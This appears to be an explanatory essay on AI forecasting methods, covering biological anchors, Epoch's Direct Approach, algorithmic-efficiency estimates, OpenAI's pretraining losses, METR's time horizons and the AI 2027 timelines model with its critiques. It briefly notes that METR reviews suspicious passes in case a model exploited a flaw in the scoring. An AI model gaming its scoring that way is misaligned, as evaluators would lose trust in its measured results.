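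They also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with 90% intervals extending from 6 to 35. A regulator worried about estimation error might prefer this kind of threshold, since an error shared by every model cancels out. However, it does not cover models that stay far below the frontier but become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

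### Biological anchors

Forecasters have also used training compute to predict when AI will transform society. The best-known attempt is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train an AI with 2020 algorithms if its effect were to rival that of the industrial revolution. Nobody had direct evidence, so Cotra used comparisons with biology, known as anchors.

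The lifetime anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The evolution anchor was the computation of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41. A genome anchor and three neural-network anchors fell mostly between these two. The neural-network anchors guessed the model's size from the brain, then extrapolated how much training a model of that size needs. They differed in how long the model must act before it learns whether it succeeded.

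Cotra gave each anchor a distribution covering many powers of ten and weighted the anchors. The three neural-network anchors got 20%, 30% and 15%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% went to the possibility that none of these would be enough. The probability that a given amount of compute would be enough is the weighted average of the anchors' probabilities.

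Cotra converted this distribution into dates using projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The median was about 2050, with 2040 under more aggressive assumptions and 2080 under more conservative ones. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because a less capable AI now seemed sufficient and partly because the anchor with the shortest training tasks seemed more plausible. No measurement could have determined the weights on the anchors, so people who quoted "2050" were largely quoting Cotra's judgment about which analogy was best. Cotra had been open about this.

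### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch published the "Direct Approach", a forecast that avoids analogies with brains. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the forecast and tests its sensitivity. The forecast's central assumption is that an AI is as good at science as a scientist if a judge can't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's over the length of a typical paper.

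A judge with perfect reasoning gains a little evidence from each token. The amount depends on the model's reducible loss, the gap between its errors in predicting text and the lowest errors possible. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as much text. Epoch estimated the compute needed to reach a given gap from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 models. Since human judges are slower than perfect ones, Epoch included a slowdown factor, with a 10th percentile of 6.6 and a 90th percentile of 433. Epoch then added projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a median of 2033 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 79% chance by 2100.

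Convergence Analysis changed the two least certain inputs.

| Inputs | Median year |
|---|---|
| Epoch's own | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5–100 | 2039 |
| Required text ten times longer | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2–5 | 2076 |

All three changes lengthen the text that a perfect judge would need. At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the factors are about 2.4, 10 and 17. Under the published Chinchilla law, reducible loss falls slowly, in proportion to compute to the power −0.154, so fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times the compute.

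Epoch's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a graph and found that the published scaling law did not fit it. Their corrected values imply an exponent of about 0.18, which reduces the three million to about 360,000. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into Epoch's code, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 operations to 10^34. The code's uncorrected median of 2054 was already 21 years later than the 2033 from another version of the same model, apparently because the code used different estimates for the judge. Even the lower compute requirement is a billion times the largest training run at the time, and nobody had tested the law anywhere near that scale. Epoch advised against putting much weight on any particular date.

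### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Analysts often combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and several timeline models depend on it. A common estimate is that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. It comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who first combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. They then assumed a simple scaling law:

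capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differed in size but not in training method. They found three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each.

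| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | about 6-fold |

Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it greatly change the estimated gain. The estimate also depends on the order of averaging. Ho and colleagues averaged the slopes and then calculated the gain, whereas averaging the three gains directly gives nearly 10-fold with an arithmetic mean and 7-fold with a geometric mean. They distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and they describe the estimate as highly uncertain, with an overall range of 1 to 50. Over three years, annual gains of 4-fold multiply effective compute by 64, and gains of 20-fold by 8,000.

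The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some algorithms help mainly at large scale, so measured progress depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this assumption.

Earlier estimates had a similar weakness. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 or 17 months, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that such estimates could vary about tenfold depending on whether the analyst chose an easy or a hard performance target. Old models need only a little more compute to reach an easy target, but they might need an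 enormous amount to reach a hard one.

Cotra's 2020 report assumed that algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two or three years. Halving every two and a half years would cut the requirement 16-fold in a decade, while Ho and colleagues' central rate would cut it by a factor of about 60 million.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). These data seem to avoid the need to estimate compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki proposed that labs agree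 on common limits based partly on loss.

In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should slow if compute grows steadily.

"Seven times faster" refers to loss, and converting it to effective compute requires a scaling law. Using the published Chinchilla exponent, a fall in loss of 0.156 from GPT-4's 0.91 is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.4 if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is zero, or by about 23 if it is 0.5. This range is only illustrative, because Chinchilla's exponent comes from internet text and may not apply to code.

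Extending the steep segment after the bend is also a structural assumption. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using a backlog of unused compute. If so, the steep segment reflects catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year on average, less than half the recent rate. Mowshowitz (2026) also raises doubts about the measurements in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

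Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) reports that among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss has risen 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% interval 35–75%). Two broad capability indices show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's losses. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

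## Measuring how long a task an AI can complete

Compute and pretraining loss are indirect guides to what an AI model can do, whereas METR's time horizons come from tests on actual tasks, mostly in software. METR's chart of these time horizons is among the best known in AI, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with encouraging early calls to slow AI development. They also point out that the chart plots statistical estimates, not physical measurements like those in the long record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, to which some people have compared it.

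### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Typically, about four contractors make timed attempts at each task, and METR bases the task's length on the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long someone who already knows the project would take.

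An AI model then attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's staff review suspicious passes in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. The time the AI takes doesn't affect the result. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and AI models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve for the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

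p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that give the observed passes and failures the highest likelihood, with less weight on each task from a large family. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any probability:

- horizon at probability p: h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
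- 50% horizon: h
- 80% horizon: h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. That makes β about 0.87 and the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio the paper reports. If β were close to zero, long tasks would be hardly any harder than short ones, and the horizon would mean very little. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method to other kinds of work, excluded benchmarks on which a doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models.

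METR computes its 95% intervals with the bootstrap, the random redrawing of tasks described earlier. It draws task families, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Each redraw gives a horizon, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these horizons.

Drawing whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task add little information. If attempts were independent and succeeded with the probabilities that METR's type of curve predicts, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens on 83% of tasks. An interval based only on the number of attempts would therefore be much too narrow.

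### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how its fitting method used regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. The penalty grew with the square of β, which pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR researcher Alexander Barry then tested how much other choices in the analysis mattered.

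A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's horizon. A strong model succeeds on most tasks in the suite, so most of its results lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50%. If the curve becomes shallower but still passes through the bulk of those results, its right-hand side rises and the crossing moves to longer tasks. A weak model's results lie mostly to the right of the crossing, so a shallower curve shortens its horizon. The old penalty therefore exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models.

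Careless failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, as the penalty does. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, so failures there affect the fit much more than failures on harder tasks. A failure at a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while a failure at a task with even odds lowers it by only 0.69. A few failures on one-minute tasks can therefore outweigh many results on long ones, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

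Barry demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours.

Several other curves are less sensitive to easy tasks. One has a reliability ceiling, which caps the success rate at 99.5% even on the simplest task, roughly in line with research on how often people make mistakes. Another replaces the logistic curve with a Cauchy curve, whose thick tails give a higher probability to occasional failures on easy tasks. Barry also tried rolling averages and other methods that don't assume a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

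Barry repeatedly left out one task family, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, which is about 30% below METR's headline number. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy and found that the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of them. Most of the results in these comparisons come from tasks well under 8 hours, though, so they are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve for longer tasks.

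The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. Both come from the same two parameters, so getting better at very hard tasks can flatten a model's curve and shorten its 80% horizon, even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. In its January note on limitations, METR describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought". In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss let tasks of the same human length differ in their difficulty for AI and concluded, contrary to Barry, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. That analysis treats METR's human times as exact, and any errors in them would look like extra differences in difficulty. The 80% horizon might be twice as long as reported or a tenth as long, which makes it too uncertain to be very informative.

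METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which might be the most useful one for safety-critical work. Opus 4.6's fitted curve implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Barry's altered results for easy tasks would raise it to between four and five minutes.

### A handful of long tasks

Most of METR's tasks are private, but 34 of the 228 have public instructions and solutions, which might have been in a model's training data. For most models, using only the private tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

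Almost the whole drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The suite includes only five of them, all public. On one, the earlier Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation tasks in general, where the aim is to make some measurable quantity as good as possible. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Even if every success was legitimate, nearly five hours of the headline number depended on METR having included a few optimisation problems.

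The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. Barry modelled the errors in human times as lognormal and estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For expert estimates, the factor is 4. Errors of this size make the longest tasks look longer than they are. A suite has many more 4-hour tasks than 15-hour ones, so a task recorded as 15 hours is quite likely to be a shorter task whose length was overestimated, but a model that completes it still gets credit for 15 hours of work.

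Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one caps task lengths at 8 hours, which reduces recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other adds artificial errors to the task lengths, records how the horizons change as the errors grow, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizons without errors. This lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%.

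The table puts these results for Opus 4.6 together. Some of the figures without an exact value follow from percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for every AI model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
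| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR replies that estimates from reasonable alternatives mostly fall within its intervals, and every 50% horizon in the table falls within the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours. The bootstrap already accounts for the selection of tasks, the largest source of uncertainty in Barry's analysis, at least for tasks like METR's. But changes can add up to an estimate outside the interval. Combining private tasks, the correction for errors and a reliability ceiling gives 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below the lower bound.

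The interval is also so wide that many different estimates would fall inside it. The alternatives in the table all lower the 50% horizon, so readers should expect the true value to be somewhat below 12 hours rather than equally likely to fall above or below it. The bootstrap can't reveal this kind of bias because every random draw uses the same curve and the same recorded task lengths.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

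METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept the shared slope but replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer. All the models shared the same spline, which converts human minutes to difficulty for AI.

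The conversion from task length to difficulty is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder than a typical 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

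Of the two versions of the model, Model 1 only adds the spline. Model 2 also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and for the fact that repeated attempts tend to agree. The technique, item-response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

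Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so this work corrects the chart's estimates from the GPT-4 era but barely changes the recent headline numbers.

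Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 gives each AI an ability score that doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than Model 2's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show the models' relative abilities well, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. But people find the chart easy to understand because it uses minutes. They also warn that nobody knows what the conversion looks like for tasks longer than those in the suite. It could have another flat stretch, which models would cross quickly, or a steep one.

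### How stable is the doubling time?

The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons. In the November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, the doubling time changed by less than 10% while the horizons shifted by up to a factor of 2.3. As with estimates of training compute, an error that multiplies every value by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Including random errors in the human times widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%.

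A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. A serious error in measuring a model's horizon would therefore cause only a fairly small error in the estimated date when models reached that level.

Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope of a long trend line only slightly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Using the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 lengthens this to just 5.2 months. The same correction matters much more over a short period. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling every two months, while going from 5 to 7 implies one every four or five.

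The bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test would also change the slope of the trend line. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to stronger professionals, who finished them in half the time an average professional would need. Progress would then be faster than METR reports. If this advantage grew steadily across a 1,000-fold range of task lengths, the measured doubling time would be about 10% too long. If it grew only between 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, where recent models have made their gains, the recent doubling time would be 25% too long.

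The choice of period makes a larger difference than any of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026 several news reports said that METR's original chart showed them doubling every four months, but that figure comes from a later version of the data. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every four months is 8-fold.

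A different definition of the horizon can also change the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with METR's human contractors, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which the AI is at least as reliable as the humans. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

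Much of that difference could come from how the new horizon is defined. It is the task length at which the falling reliability curves for AI and humans cross, and if the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in one moves the crossing a long way. With logistic curves, a human slope 72% as steep as the AI slope would turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into one of 1.9 months. If an AI model were more reliable than people at every length, this horizon would be infinite. The measure is a sensible way to ask when AI will match human reliability, but its doubling time isn't comparable with METR's.

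### Running out of tasks

The headline numbers became less reliable during 2026 because the best models were completing almost all of METR's tasks. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated" and said the method needed longer tasks.

This is why Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Some of the bootstrap's random draws leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, so the curve doesn't fall to 50% until it reaches lengths for which METR has no data. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the long tasks are few and their lengths are more often guesses.

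On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. It reported the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which was more honest than giving a single number. But the interval overlaps most of Opus 4.6's, so we can't tell from these two results alone how much better the newer model was.

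METR released results from a new task suite on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update on capabilities relevant to AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The old suite could not have supported the work-week figure, because all of its tasks were shorter than 40 hours.

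The new figure of 3.6 months is 10% below the earlier four, a difference about as large as the shifts ErnestScribbler produced by analyzing a single dataset in different ways. METR also changed the tasks, and Opus 4.6's result shows how much a horizon can depend on a few of them. The new figure is therefore good evidence that rapid growth has continued, but weak evidence that it has sped up since the four-month estimate.

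The new suite also shows more clearly what kind of work the horizon covers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and a program can't easily check the answers. The original paper had already found much lower performance on messier tasks.

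Companies' data on their own use of AI support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons inferred from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam had to infer METR's horizons using a separate capability index and the 80% horizon is the less reliable of METR's two figures. Still, changing the curve in Barry's tests never moved a horizon by anywhere near a factor of 30. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

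## Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone

METR's time horizons describe models that already exist. To predict when AI will be able to take over a whole job, such as programming at an AI company, forecasters have to extend the trend to a level nobody has observed. A timeline model combines the current level, the level the milestone requires, and a growth curve between the two.

For exponential growth, the formula is short. If the horizon is now *h*, the milestone requires a horizon of *H*, and the horizon doubles every *T* months, then:

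months until the milestone = T × log₂(H/h)

Nobody knows h, H or T exactly, so forecasters give each a distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which each run produces one arrival date. The median forecast is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Their milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought the milestone required a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought 10 years.

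Each assigned roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a superexponential curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, *n* doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. The table applies both curves to their median inputs, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The last row shows an absurd requirement for comparison.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
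|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 52.8 | 238 months | 45 months |

The disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland changes the forecast by more than two years with exponential growth, but by less than eight months with the superexponential curve. On that curve, raising the requirement to a trillion years adds only another eight months.

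In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal worked through the model and its code. titotal pointed out that this curve always reaches infinity at T/0.1 (45 months here), whatever the current and required levels. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median was 2035. titotal acknowledged that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, but the forecasters then needed evidence that it suited those years.

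The model's wide range of dates also left out uncertainty where it mattered most, because the forecasters fixed two inputs. Every run started at exactly 15 minutes, and every superexponential run assumed that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. Lifland's requirement is 37 months away at 10%, but 51 months away at 5% and 28 months away at 15%.

Most of the other inputs had lognormal distributions. One was the horizon doubling time when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Its 10% quantile was half a month and its 90% quantile was 18 months. A lognormal with those quantiles has a median of 3 months, a mean of 8 months and a mode of less than two weeks. In one run in ten, horizons doubled every two weeks or faster, before any further acceleration. These fast runs came from the very wide range rather than the lognormal shape. An inverse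 Gaussian, another distribution with a long upper tail, has almost the same 10% and 90% quantiles when its mean and variance are the same.

Some of titotal's objections concerned differences between the write-up and the code:

- **The "exponential" curve.** The forecasters assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and they applied this to every curve. Even their "exponential" case was therefore superexponential. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, compared with 1.1 at the start of the simulation. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster.
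- **RE-Bench.** The write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best human. The simulation didn't use the result. Each forecaster entered a range of dates directly, and Lifland's 80% interval ran to January 2031, while the fitted curve's ended in early 2027. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list the ranges.
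- **The published graph.** A graph on the *AI 2027* website said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. By then, members of the team had been comparing new AI models with it in public.

The RE-Bench fit also shows how a sensitivity analysis can leave out the values that matter. The forecasters guessed that scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But they were forecasting when AI would score 1.5, which it would never do if the ceiling were 1.4.

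Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and promised to explain the speed-ups and the RE-Bench adjustments more clearly. They defended the ceiling of 2.0, arguing that reference solutions already scored 1.0 and that there was reason to think much higher scores were possible.

They kept superexponential growth, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less extra skill than going from one day to ten. They also defended using judgement where data were lacking, and described their model as the least bad one available. An updated version had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland thought the chance should be significantly lower, though still above 10%, for someone very confident that horizons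 would not grow superexponentially on their own.

They were right that every forecast of this kind requires judgement. But a simulation adds no evidence for the guesses that go into it, and the 2025 write-up made it hard to tell which inputs were guesses.

### The year in the title

When the AI 2027 team began writing its scenario, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027. By the launch it was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a four-in-five chance that things would go more slowly.

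In a forecast of an arrival date, the mode is usually earlier than the median. The milestone can't arrive before today, but it could be decades away, so the distribution has a long upper tail.

A step-by-step story can widen the gap. Suppose a milestone lies five stages away and each stage has a lognormal duration with a median of 6 months and a log-standard-deviation of 0.8. The most likely duration of each stage is about 3 months, so an author who always picks the likeliest duration reaches the milestone in the story after 16 months. The most likely total is about 33 months and the median is about 38, because all five stages are unlikely to be that short.

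Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as its forecast, and newspapers later compared that year with a median and reported a delay. In November 2026, Naam calculated that the 80% horizons in the scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. This comparison is a reasonable test of the scenario but a weaker test of the team's forecasts, which gave most of their probability to slower progress.

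### Curves that agree about the past

Forecasters have to choose a curve, and the data so far are little help. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon before 2030, at which point the other had a horizon of a few months.

The four curves that Jonas Moss fitted in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* have the same problem. The table gives the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years.

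| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Superexponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The exponential and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for a time horizon of one month, and 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years. The choice of curve therefore matters less if the milestone requires only a short horizon. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date, so someone who expected a singularity in 2029 would still expect it then after seeing every result METR had published.

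METR's staff objected that Moss had left out models from before 2024, and that this might favour some curves over others. Moss added those models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter test. Using four measures of capability, including METR's time horizons, it fitted eight curves to the early part of each dataset, predicted the later results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This form of cross-validation penalises curves that fit old data closely but predict new data poorly.

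On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. (The horizons were on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth.) The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems with tight limits on attempts and tools, a single straight line for all models gave the best predictions.

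This is good evidence that progress sped up, at least in programming and mathematics, but it doesn't show which curve forecasters should use for the 2030s. Several superexponential curves did nearly as well on the three measures, and Epoch said it could not determine a precise growth rate. Its main test extended only six months ahead, while Moss's curves take years to diverge. The result does suggest an alternative to superexponential growth, in which the trend jumped once to a faster exponential and may stay there.

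### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since titotal's critique. The medians in the table are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the "superhuman coder" in the project's 2025 forecasts.

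| Revision | New data | Changed judgements | Changed structure | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | – | Smaller speed-ups from AI before full automation | One new model for coding and later milestones | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | METR's new task suite and three more AI models | Shorter doubling time; Kokotajlo's required horizon cut from 3 years to 1 | – | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
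| August 2026 | Anthropic staff surveys and company revenue | Weights on three methods; adjustments to the results | Coding uplift and revenue added to horizons | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December revision made the model's date for full coding automation three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of that change to smaller assumed speed-ups. News reports that treated the later date as a response to slow progress in AI were therefore at best partly right, since much of the shift came from a changed assumption.

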